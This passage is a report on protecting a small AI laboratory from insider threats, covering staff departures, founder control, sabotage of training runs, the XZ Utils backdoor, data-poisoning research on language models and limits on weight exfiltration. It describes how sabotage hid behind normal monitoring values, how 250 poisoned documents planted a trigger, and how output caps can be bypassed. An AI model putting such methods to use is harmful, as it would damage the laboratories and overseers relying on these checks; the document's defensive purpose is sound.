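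This evidence doesn't show whether monitoring prevents more harm than it provokes, because none of it compares workplaces with and without monitoring. The safest course is probably to watch a few valuable files closely, tell everyone exactly what the logs contain and apply the same rules to the founder. Logs can also clear an innocent person, which may make staff more willing to accept them.

### Changes of duty and departure

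Staff collect access as they move between roles. An engineer who helped with one training run may still be able to delete its files two years later. The laboratory can prevent most of this by removing old access on the day a role changes and spending an hour every three months reviewing the full list. It can also pause powerful access during any long absence, but it should do so for everybody. Pausing it only for someone on medical or parental leave could look like a penalty, and in some places would be unlawful discrimination.

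The risk is greatest when someone leaves. Dawn Cappelli of CERT, quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2005), said that some organisations forget to close a former employee's access at all, while others leave one gap, which the insider finds. CERT's *Insider IT Sabotage* describes a former system administrator who permanently destroyed 18 months of cancer research.

Theft tends to happen slightly earlier. Li allegedly copied files three days before resigning. Peter Kim took secrets from the chip company Broadcom shortly before he left, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Ding also downloaded stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but he had uploaded most of them to his cloud account long before. A check of his last month would have missed those uploads, as would any check at a laboratory that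 deletes its logs after 90 days. Two years of access logs for the most valuable files would have been enough to find them.

| When | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Before a planned dismissal | Two administrators list every account, key and device the person can use, and test the backups |
| During the meeting | One administrator closes the person's access while a manager explains the decision |
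| The same day | Staff change shared passwords and cloud keys, collect the laptop, and look for scheduled programs the person left running |
| Within a week | An administrator reviews the person's file transfers as far back as the logs go, and a director holds an exit interview |
| After a month | Someone tries the old logins again |

When people resign, the laboratory can remove their access to sensitive systems and pay them through their notice period. Doing this for everyone who leaves makes it feel less like an accusation. Two weeks of this costs about $7,700 for someone on $200,000 a year. The bigger drawback is a poor handover, especially when only one person understands the data pipeline, so colleagues should keep talking to the leaver and write down what they learn.

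The laboratory should still ask leavers to certify that they have returned everything, but the signature mostly helps in court afterwards. Ding allegedly signed a false statement, and xAI accuses Li of doing something similar. A contract cannot always stop someone from joining a rival. California, for instance, voids most non-compete agreements, though a duty of confidentiality continues after the job ends.

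### When the insider is a founder

Senior people can do everything described above with less risk of being questioned. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project and later an executive at Uber. Prosecutors said he had downloaded thousands of files. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for trade secret theft and called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen." President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

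In the hypothetical laboratory, the chief executive founded the company, sits on its five-person board and controls the main cloud account. The other four directors may have the legal power to dismiss her, but she could lock them out of the account or delete the weights before they finish voting. If she also holds most of the voting shares, she may be able to replace the directors.

While everybody is on good terms, the board can adopt a rule that any three of the other four directors may suspend the chief executive's access for 14 days, with written reasons, while an outside lawyer investigates. A second administrator needs the technical means and explicit permission to carry out the suspension. The company, not the founder, should own the cloud contract and the internet domain, and the chair can keep sealed recovery credentials for both. The board should test these once a year, because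 it is easy to overlook a recovery code that no longer works. If the founder controls the votes, she has to agree to limit that control in the company's constitution or a shareholders' agreement, because otherwise she could repeal the rule.

Directors need checks as well. Most don't need access to the model weights, and a director who invests in a rival should leave the room when the board discusses unpublished techniques. Three directors could also misuse the suspension rule to win an ordinary argument about strategy, so a suspension requires written reasons and expires after 14 days.

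Staff opposition can prevent a board from using its legal power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In a laboratory of twelve, four or five resignations could have the same effect, so the board needs to know beforehand who could run the laboratory without its founder.

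## Protecting code, data and training runs from sabotage

Closing old accounts protects the laboratory from people who have left, but current staff need to change its code and data to do their jobs. The laboratory therefore also needs ways to stop one colleague from ruining the others' work, and to recover if somebody does.

A training run, the long computation that turns data into finished weights, is the most expensive thing to ruin. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's run takes 33 days on 512 rented GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, the run costs $1,280 an hour, or about $1 million in total.

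A saboteur can stop a training run by killing the program or deleting its files. Staff will notice quickly, and they can restart from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A saboteur who quietly makes the results worse while the run continues usually does more harm. The laboratory keeps paying to train a damaged model, and researchers may abandon a good method because it seemed to fail.

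### Tian Keyu and ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021. The company dismissed him in August 2024, and the story became public in October. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quoted messages from several WeChat groups claiming that malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars.

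ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

In November the company said Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to Chen in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

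The court found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his intern wages. This was far less than ByteDance had sought, and the court also rejected its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

Tian gave his account on a podcast that month. He said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that the team's leader had done nothing, so he used a program written by GPT to stall or stop that intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He accepted that this was wrong, but said he had never been short of GPUs and had not poisoned anything.

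Former colleagues published a very different account on the day the podcast came out. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, describes it in detail. The colleagues say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects. According to them, Tian altered training code so that models got worse while the monitoring screens displayed normal values. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find what they took for ordinary faults, and the colleagues say Tian attended the daily meetings about the problem.

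The former colleagues say that on 30 July someone found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. Login records showed that only the owner and Tian had used the machine. Tian said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team found files in his personal directory that they believe he used for the sabotage.

These accusations come from people who say he wronged them, and neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网科技 published its report. ByteDance's dates span two months, which is much longer than the ten days in one account and much shorter than the March to July period in the other. The reported judgment doesn't settle the matter, because a breach of contract is compatible with both accounts. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that the alleged code contradicts Tian's stated motive, because a run that is quietly failing still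 occupies its GPUs and frees none for anyone else. That is a good argument if the code was his, but this is disputed.

A small laboratory can learn from either account. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that Tian said the other intern had administrator rights. Scheduling software can give each project a fixed share of the GPUs and let only a job's owner or the person on duty stop it, and a manager can handle any remaining complaints. The former colleagues say the team's shared storage let people write in one another's directories, which avoided copying terabytes of data. The team could have avoided most of that copying by letting everyone read the shared files but only the owner change them.

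### From a laptop to the shared code

Suppose a researcher edits twelve lines of code on her laptop to change how the training program shuffles its data. She might be a saboteur, someone might have broken into her laptop, or a colleague might alter the code after she sends it.

The main defence is to apply the two-person rule to the code as well as the weights. The repository, which holds the official copy of the code, accepts an engineer's change only after an authorised colleague approves it. The software has to stop engineers from approving their own changes, and it has to cancel a colleague's approval if the engineer makes any further edit. The rule must also bind administrators, because otherwise one of them could switch it off, make a change and switch it on again.

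Each person signs the change with their own private key, stored on a physical device. The signature is a number computed from that key and the exact text, so it stops matching if anybody alters a character. It proves whose key was used to sign which version, but not that the change is harmless or that the key's owner made the signature.

Researchers reasonably object to applying this everywhere because, as 虎嗅 points out, altering libraries and patching PyTorch is everyday work for people who debug large training runs. The laboratory can let them work freely in an experimental area with its own machines, and require approval only for code that will reach the main run. If there are 20 such changes a week and each takes an approver 20 minutes, the rule takes under seven hours a week, or about 1.4% of the staff's time. Changes made by AI agents need the same approval, from a person other than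 the one who set the agent to work.

One person should be able to pause the run, because a pause costs $1,280 an hour and destroys nothing, but resuming it with altered code should require two people.

### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

A researcher's twelve lines of code also depend on hundreds of packages that strangers wrote and nobody at the laboratory has read. In 2024 an attacker nearly used one such package to break into many of the world's Linux servers.

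XZ Utils is a file-compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 the account was publishing official releases.

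The 24 February 2024 release of the compression software XZ Utils contained a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers through their remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than normal, and he published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoored versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, not the stable ones companies generally use.

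A two-person rule would have done little for XZ Utils, because Jia Tan had become one of the two people who would have approved changes. The account had earned that role through two years of real work, so a long trial period would not have exposed it either. A laboratory of twelve runs a similar risk when an overworked engineer hands the dull jobs to a keen newcomer. Limiting what any trusted person can do alone is safer than relying on how long the others have known them.

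The laboratory can record the exact version and cryptographic hash of each outside package and refuse anything that doesn't match, so that a poisoned update cannot enter the training system automatically. Laptops should still update automatically, but packages for the main run should change only with two people's approval. Waiting a fortnight before adopting a new version also helps, because somebody else may find the fault first. A fortnight would not have been long enough in the XZ case, where Freund's warning came almost five weeks after the first bad release. Waiting longer leaves known security holes open, so urgent fixes need a faster route.

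The laboratory also has to check the build, the step that turns source code into the program the machines run. A build is reproducible if two people using the same source on separate computers get exactly the same file. If the hashes of the two files differ, one of the computers may have added something to its file.

This check can't detect a backdoor that is already in the source used for the build. Part of the XZ backdoor's trigger was in the release package but not in the public repository. Two people who built from the package would have got identical files, both with the backdoor. Building from the repository would have left the trigger out, but release packages often contained extra files, so a mismatch between the package and the repository might not have alarmed anyone on its own.

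The approved build has to be the one that runs. According to the former ByteDance colleagues, the altered code was in a library installed on the machine, so nobody reviewing the project's own code would have seen it. The laboratory can have every machine check its software against the approved build's hash before joining the run, make the software files read-only, and alert two people whenever somebody logs in to a machine during training.

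### A few bad documents

Nobody can read all the training data, and a small amount of poisoned data may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint experiment in which they trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words, and was intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

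The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

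Producing gibberish is easy to measure and not very dangerous. The researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing subtly faulty code. The laboratory's model is more than five times as large as the biggest one they tested. An outsider would also have to get the documents into the data set, but an employee could simply add a file.

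Checking a sample of the data would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. If the laboratory trains its model on 1.4 billion documents and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 in 560 chance of including even one.

The laboratory can keep a record of each data file's source, the date, the person who added it, the program that cleaned it and the hash of the cleaned file. Two people approve the record, and the training program rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. This stops anyone from slipping in documents after approval. It doesn't remove poisoned data that was already in the source, but if the staff later distrust a website or a contractor, they can use the record to find everything that came from there and retrain without it.

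### Settings, logs and test results

A training run also depends on its settings, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. A saboteur who changes one digit can waste a week, and the change can look like a typing error. The organisation should therefore keep the settings in the repository under the two-person rule, and the program that starts the run should record the hashes of the code, settings, data list and software the run uses.

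That record is useful only if a saboteur can't rewrite it. The training machines should send their logs straight to a separate account, where researchers can read them but not edit or delete them. Someone who never starts training runs should administer that account. File dates are poor evidence by themselves because anyone with administrator rights can reset them. The former ByteDance colleagues say this happened there.

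Checkpoints need similar protection. The laboratory can save one to separate storage every 12 hours and record its hash immediately, so that nobody can later swap in an altered copy unnoticed. The storage should prevent anyone, even an administrator, from overwriting or deleting files for 90 days. A full training checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it includes the working values needed to resume training. For this model, each checkpoint takes up about 1 TB and the whole run produces 66 TB. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them all costs about $1,300 a month.

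Somebody could also falsify a model's test results without changing the model, either to hide damage or to make a rival's method look bad. The former ByteDance colleagues accuse Tian of presenting an openly available image model to them as his own project's work, though 虎嗅 cautions that there is no public technical evidence for this. The laboratory can guard against such a swap by having someone who didn't train the model load the checkpoint, confirm its hash and run the tests, including some questions the training team has never seen.

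### Repeating part of a run

The laboratory can check for sabotage that may not be obvious in the logs by repeating part of a training run. Restarting from the same checkpoint, with the same code, settings and data in the same order, should produce nearly the same weights. Small differences are normal, because GPUs working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The laboratory can measure how large these differences usually are by running the same hour of training twice on clean machines. If the weights from the original run differ from the repeated ones by much more than that, something else was different in the original run.

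The staff need to start from a checkpoint they trust, meaning that its hash matches the log and they have no reason to think anyone had interfered by the time it was saved. They also need to repeat the work on other machines, with a fresh build of the software. Otherwise they may reproduce the sabotage.

The laboratory could save pairs of checkpoints an hour apart, at 20 random times during the run, and later rerun the training between each pair. This would cost $25,600, or about 2.5% of the run. If tampering affected one hour in ten at random, 20 samples would have an 88% chance of including an affected hour. If it affected one hour in a hundred, the chance would be only 18%. The times have to stay secret, because a saboteur who knew them could leave those hours alone.

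Repeating an hour of training from a backup cannot expose a harmful change that two people approved, or poisoned examples in the approved data, because the original run and the repeat would both include them. If staff suspect a change, they can repeat the hour with the previous version of the code and see whether the model learns better. Each repeat also tests whether the backup works.

### Recovering from three days' damage

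Suppose somebody tampers with the laboratory's training run after 20 days, and a colleague notices three days later. The staff pause the run, suspend the suspect's access and copy the logs and the affected machines before cleaning anything. They then work out when the tampering began, choose a checkpoint from before that time and rebuild the software from approved code.

In the worst case, the last good checkpoint was saved 12 hours before the tampering. The laboratory still pays for its GPUs during the two-day investigation.

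| What the laboratory pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Repeating the three damaged days | $92,160 |
| Repeating up to 12 hours before them | $15,360 |
| Two days of idle GPUs | $61,440 |
| 13 staff-days, at $200,000 a year each | $11,800 |
| **Total** | **$180,760** |

The run finishes five and a half days late. If the saboteur had also deleted every checkpoint, the laboratory would have to repeat all 23 days, and the total cost would be about $780,000. Protected storage, at $1,300 a month, is therefore probably the most cost-effective measure in the plan.

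The estimate depends heavily on dating the tampering correctly. If the staff restart from a checkpoint that is already damaged, they will pay for the same days a third time. Going back one extra day costs $30,720, which is worth paying when the logs are unclear.

### How the two-person rule fails

Two people who agree to cheat can defeat the rule. The laboratory can make this harder by having software choose the approver at random. An author with one accomplice among seven possible approvers then has a one in seven chance of drawing that person. If the author can withdraw and resubmit the change, the chance rises to 54% within five attempts, so someone should investigate repeated withdrawals. For the few actions that could destroy everything, such as closing the backup account, the laboratory can use threshold custody to require three or more people.

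One person can also act as two people by using a colleague's login. This is quite likely in a small office, where people lend each other laptops and leave security keys plugged in. The laboratory must treat lending a security key as a serious breach, even between friends.

Haste is a more ordinary problem. If the run fails at 2 a.m., the person on duty will know that each idle hour costs $1,280 and will want quick approval from a sleepy colleague. Leaving the GPUs idle until 8 a.m. would cost $7,680, far less than repairing three days of damage. The board should approve that expense in advance so that nobody feels they must justify waiting.

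The most common failure is probably that people approve changes without reading them. The approver usually knows and likes the author, has their own work to do, and has seen many harmless changes in a row. The laboratory can limit each change to about 200 lines and ask the approver to write a sentence explaining what the change does. Even a careful reader can miss sabotage, however. The XZ attacker hid much of the backdoor in test files that looked like meaningless data.

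With the staff's agreement, a director can occasionally submit changes that contain harmless planted faults and count how many are approved. If approvers miss half of the faults, the board should rely less on the approval rule and pay for more repeated hours.

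## Keeping weights and research ideas from being stolen

The two-person rule for code changes does not prevent theft, because a thief only needs to read the code. The laboratory therefore needs separate defences against copying, and those that protect its weights do very little to protect its ideas.

The main difference between weights and research ideas is size. The weights take up 140 GB, so copying them out takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 13 days, which gives somebody a reasonable chance of noticing. A two-page training recipe is only about 6 KB of text and takes a twentieth of a second at the slower speed. Even the 2,000 or so pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would take less than a minute at that speed as plain text.

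Weights and research ideas are also useful to different thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen insight, unlike stolen weights, gives the thief no immediate ability, but the thief can apply it to every model they build afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned the method before its publication could have improved each of their later language models. The thief would have needed computers, data and engineers, or a buyer who had them.

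Protecting ideas still starts with the weights, because an expert who studies the file can sometimes work out the techniques behind it.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND (2024) listed eight urgent priorities for companies with the most advanced models, and judged most of them feasible within about a year. Five suit a small laboratory well: keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the interfaces through which people use them, paying outsiders to attack the system, and running a programme against insider threats. RAND also recommended a written security plan, several layers of defence, and confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while a processor is using them. It considered confidential computing unready for production in mid-2024, so the laboratory should ask its cloud provider what is available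 now.

The laboratory probably has more copies of its weights than it realises. Its training run produced 66 checkpoints, each containing a version of the weights. The laboratory also has an offline backup, the copy that staff use for research, and perhaps some compressed versions made for tests. A version with four bits per weight takes only 35 GB, and RAND warns that such versions can still perform well.

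Staff need the checkpoints to recover from sabotage, so they can't delete them during the run. They can encrypt the checkpoints in the protected storage and have two administrators release one when a colleague needs it. Once the finished model has passed its tests and the 90-day lock has expired, staff can delete all but a few checkpoints. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every new full copy of the weights.

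RAND's security level 3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code beside the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. A laboratory of twelve is already below all three limits, so they don't help it. It can instead count the people who could copy the weights without anyone else's cooperation, and try to reduce that number to zero.

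### Using the model without copying it

Most research uses the model without reading the weights file. At level 3, RAND recommends that even authorised staff access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.

The simplest such software accepts text and returns text, which is enough for most testing. For researchers who train the model further, RAND suggests two functions that pass numbers forwards and backwards through the model, as training requires, without revealing the weights. Somebody has to review each function for possible misuse, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let a program copy a whole 70-billion-weight model by calling it repeatedly.

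RAND's most flexible option is a computer with no network connection, in a room that no phone or storage device may enter or leave. Researchers can run any code on it. This is expensive for a company whose model fills several terabytes, but a single machine with four large GPUs could run the laboratory's model. That machine might cost about $150,000, as much as everything else in the plan's first-year row combined.

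These restrictions hinder interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. RAND notes that many existing research tools, including popular debugging and interpretability software, give the user full access to the weights. An AI safety laboratory may do a lot of interpretability research. Its staff can develop their methods on a public model of similar size with ordinary tools, then run the finished program on the private model through a reviewed interface. This will take them somewhat longer, and they will miss some discoveries that depend on exploring the private model freely.

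### Limiting what leaves

The laboratory can also let researchers run code freely alongside the weights but cap the amount of data that comes out. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB. The cap limits theft even by an attack that nobody has thought of, as long as the attacker cannot remove or bypass it.

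RAND gives 400 KB per hour as an example of a cap, at which the whole file would take 40 years to copy out. (RAND converts this cap to about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about 900.) However, a thief could take a compressed copy or only part of the file, and RAND points out that in some model designs a quarter of the weights might be useful alone. It advises setting limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size, which means 14 GB for the laboratory.

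| Speed limit | Full file (140 GB) | Compressed copy (35 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (14 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3 days | 31 hours |
| 400 KB per hour | 40 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 160 KB per hour | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

A limit of 1 megabit per second therefore gives less protection than it first seemed, because a thief might be able to take a useful copy over a weekend. The slowest limit in the table follows another RAND suggestion, that the data leaving each year should total less than 1% of the size of the weights. RAND also describes a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, but intended it for models of a terabyte or more. At the laboratory, three researchers who pooled their quotas could take 14 GB in less than five months.

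RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. The harm depends a lot on what people send out. Suppose a researcher tests the model on 10,000 questions and each answer is 4 KB. Sending out all 40 MB of answers at 160 KB per hour would take more than ten days. Thiergart and colleagues recommend processing such results inside the protected area. If a program there marks the answers and sends out only whether each one is right or wrong, the transfer takes under four minutes. The researcher can then request the few dozen full answers that look strange.

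The boundary also has to enclose both the training machines and the checkpoint storage, with a fast connection between them, because each checkpoint is about 1 TB and would take three months to cross a connection of 1 megabit per second. The offline backup has to be stored outside the boundary, and two people can make that copy together.

Because the laboratory rents its computers, it can set the cap only in software, and a cloud administrator can switch the cap off. With many providers, an administrator can also share a stored disk with another customer's account, which transfers the file without using the slow connection. Both actions should require two people. RAND asks for hardware limits only at level 4, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for them in their draft for level 5.

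All of this becomes harder if the laboratory sells access to the model, because it then has to send answers to customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing text before sending it, since text generally compresses better than weights do. It also suggests having a weaker model write to the customer, and letting the stronger model give only very short answers to the weaker model's questions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking customers' identities and blocking every outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request. It reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

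A customer can also gain much of the model's value without stealing the weights. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. It also reports that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model by querying it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody had a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be certain that its weights could not get out. The laboratory should therefore weigh the risk of theft when deciding whether to sell access.

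### Outside testers and watchful colleagues

RAND's level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is twice the laboratory's staff, so the laboratory has to buy most of its security testing from outside. As RAND recommends, it can give the testers its designs, code and an ordinary employee's login so that they start with an insider's access.

If the budget is small, giving the testers a narrow task will reveal more than asking them to look for weaknesses in general. For example, an administrator can put a 140 GB file of random numbers beside the weights and ask the testers to get 1 GB of it out within a week without setting off an alert. This checks the cap, the logs and the staff's reactions together, and does no damage if the testers succeed.

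The organisation can afterwards keep the random file as a decoy in a folder that nobody has a reason to open. RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective, but this one costs only about $3 a month to store, and there would be few innocent explanations for an alert that someone had opened it.

The laboratory's insider programme is mostly its existing rules for hiring, complaints and departures. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but in most cases there is no sign in the report that colleagues would have helped. The US National Security Agency turned to technical and procedural checks after its contractor Edward Snowden copied a large number of secret files. According to Tschirhart and Stockton,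 it now requires two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data.

### Dividing ideas into compartments

A two-page recipe is short enough to get past any output cap, and it can't be kept only on a server because the people who use it remember it. An organisation can still limit how many people learn it by using compartments, which are bodies of information open only to a named list of people who need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central principle of protecting insights. Compartments reduce how much an attacker gets from one break-in and how many people know everything.

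The study's level 1 has no compartments. At level 2 they are informal, and managers share sensitive work only with the people who need it. At level 3 the organisation gives each compartment a codeword and a list of members, writes down what it contains, and has each member sign a separate confidentiality agreement. Software enforces the lists and records what passes between compartments.

Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so that a stolen key opens only one compartment. The operating system also tracks secret files and blocks copies from going anywhere unapproved. Level 5 adds separate buildings, staff and suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide where to draw the boundaries between compartments. It might, for example, separate its present methods from its future plans, or general techniques from those that matter for dangerous abilities.

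### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing than its competitors use. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses the training data. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so she can decide what data to look for next.

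| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full recipe, which a colleague pastes into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe, from any of those accounts or from her laptop |
| 1 | The full recipe, from the training team's internal files | The recipe, from any employee's login |
| 2 | A summary from the training team's leader, after her manager asks for it | Her own team's material and the summary |
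| 3 | A summary without the techniques or settings, through a channel that logs the transfer | The same, but a series of requests to different compartments sets off an alert |
| 4 | A similar summary, after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, even with full control of her team's servers, because the recipe is under different keys |
| 5 | A similar summary, on a storage device that two people hand over | The same, and no digital route to the recipe; the attacker has to recruit a member of the other compartment or break into its building |

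An attacker who controls all of Dr. Chen's servers at level 4 or 5 might learn a little about the recipe, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the attacker would learn nothing. The attacker would presumably find her summary of how the recipe responds to different data, and a good summary might give an expert a hint about how the recipe works.

Dr. Chen receives almost the same information at every level from 2 upwards. The biggest improvement comes between levels 1 and 2, and takes FrontierOrg only a few conversations. The higher levels mostly remove ways around the rule. At level 2, the team leader could still send the full recipe to save time, and only good judgement prevents this.

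The example makes a case for compartments without testing them, and it barely covers what Dr. Chen loses. She cannot check the summary, so if the training team has misread its own results, she will choose the wrong data, even though she may be the person best placed to spot the mistake. She also has to know what to ask, and by level 5 she no longer knows who works on the recipe.

### Compartments and the atomic bomb

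The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual historical comparison. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to Tschirhart and Stockton, and most of them knew only what their own jobs required. The same article describes how the army separated working groups at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and how staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

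Los Alamos was more open for its scientists than that description suggests. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted them to discuss problems across group boundaries, which they could do at a regular colloquium. One of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb's design. He confessed in 1950.

Fuchs may have learned more from open discussion than he would have in a strict compartment. But his job included calculations on implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb, so any compartment for that secret would have had to include him. A compartment can only keep a secret from people who don't need it for their work. No one can say how much longer the bomb would have taken if the scientists had talked less.

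A modern project might confine its harshest rules to a few people. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that even level 5 would restrict only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models, because most staff don't need to read the weights. In a laboratory of twelve, though, nearly everyone could be in that group. Dean Ball, a researcher they also interviewed, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A small laboratory that copied such rules would give its own staff the same reason to leave.

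### Two or three compartments for twelve people

At FrontierOrg, a compartment can contain a whole team, but in a laboratory of twelve it can easily end up with only one or two people, which makes mistakes and sabotage harder to catch. If only one person understands the recipe, a colleague who approves a change to it cannot judge whether the change is sound.

Compartments also make the random choice of approver less effective. In a compartment of four, an author has three possible approvers instead of seven. If one of them is an accomplice, the author has a one in three chance of drawing that person on each attempt, and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. In a compartment of two, the author always knows who the approver will be.

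Small compartments are also vulnerable to staff leaving. Suppose each person has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. A compartment of two has a 28% chance of losing at least one member that year, which would leave nobody to check the remaining person's work. A compartment of four has only about a 1% chance of shrinking to one person or none, though the true figure is somewhat higher because friends often leave together. If the last person who understands the recipe leaves and two colleagues need three months to work it out again, the laboratory loses $100,000 in salaries alone.

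Three people is therefore a sensible minimum for any compartment, and four is better. The laboratory could divide its work like this.

| Information | What it covers | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all staff | Published methods, shared code, data sources, overall test scores and plans | All twelve |
| Training compartment | Unpublished techniques and settings for the main run | Four researchers and engineers |
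| Improvement compartment | Methods that strengthen a finished model, and detailed results on dangerous abilities | Four others |
| Weights compartment | Storage, the interface to the model, the output cap and the keys | The chief executive, the second cloud administrator and one engineer |

The twelfth person handles contracts, pay and the office, and belongs to no compartment. The improvement compartment is separate because an outsider who learned its techniques could use them on a public model. If the laboratory has no such techniques, two compartments are enough, and more people can check the training work.

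The training code can stay open to everyone if the secret settings and techniques are in a small private folder that the program loads when it starts. If three of the 20 changes each week touch that folder, only those three need an approver from the training compartment, and anyone on the usual list can approve the other 17.

Questions between compartments can be handled as in Dr. Chen's example at level 2. A researcher asks any member of the other compartment, who writes a half-page reply, and a second member checks that the reply is accurate and doesn't reveal too much. If the writer and the checker each spend half an hour per question, five questions a week take five hours, or about 1% of the staff's time.

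Summaries alone won't catch errors inside a compartment. Every three months, the laboratory can give someone from outside the compartment full access that expires after a week, and ask them to repeat an important result. This gradually spreads the secret, but it also gives the laboratory someone who could take over in an emergency, which is probably a good trade for such a small staff.

The laboratory chose only level 2 for its unpublished techniques, so it does not need codewords or separate confidentiality agreements. The staff need a meeting room with a door, because they share one office and a colleague can overhear a technique more easily than steal a file. They should also wipe the whiteboard after each meeting.

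### Signs that the scheme has failed

Compartments often fail because somebody is in a hurry. A researcher needs an answer before a deadline, and a friend pastes the recipe into the team chat. Two engineers share an account because one of them is waiting for access. Someone makes a compressed copy of the weights for a weekend experiment and forgets to delete it. None of them means any harm, but each makes theft easier.

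The laboratory can check for these problems in about half a day each month. An administrator can search the storage for files larger than 10 GB, which would find compressed copies of the weights as well as full ones. The search would miss a copy that a thief had split into small pieces, so the laboratory still needs the access logs. To find leaked recipes, a member of the training compartment can put an unusual phrase in the secret documents and search the chat and shared folders for it. Logins from two places at the same time suggest that people are sharing an account.

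The quarterly access review can cover the compartment membership lists. If nobody has asked a question across a compartment boundary for two months, the work may be separate, or staff may have found an easier way to get answers unofficially. A manager can ask them which it is. If the official route takes three days, people will avoid it, and speeding it up will do more good than reminding them of the rules.

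Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with broad access to an organisation's code may accidentally reveal secret material to someone who isn't allowed to open the file it came from. The laboratory should give each assistant no more access than the person using it has, and keep private folders out of any index that all staff share. An assistant that runs on another company's computers also sends that company whatever it reads.

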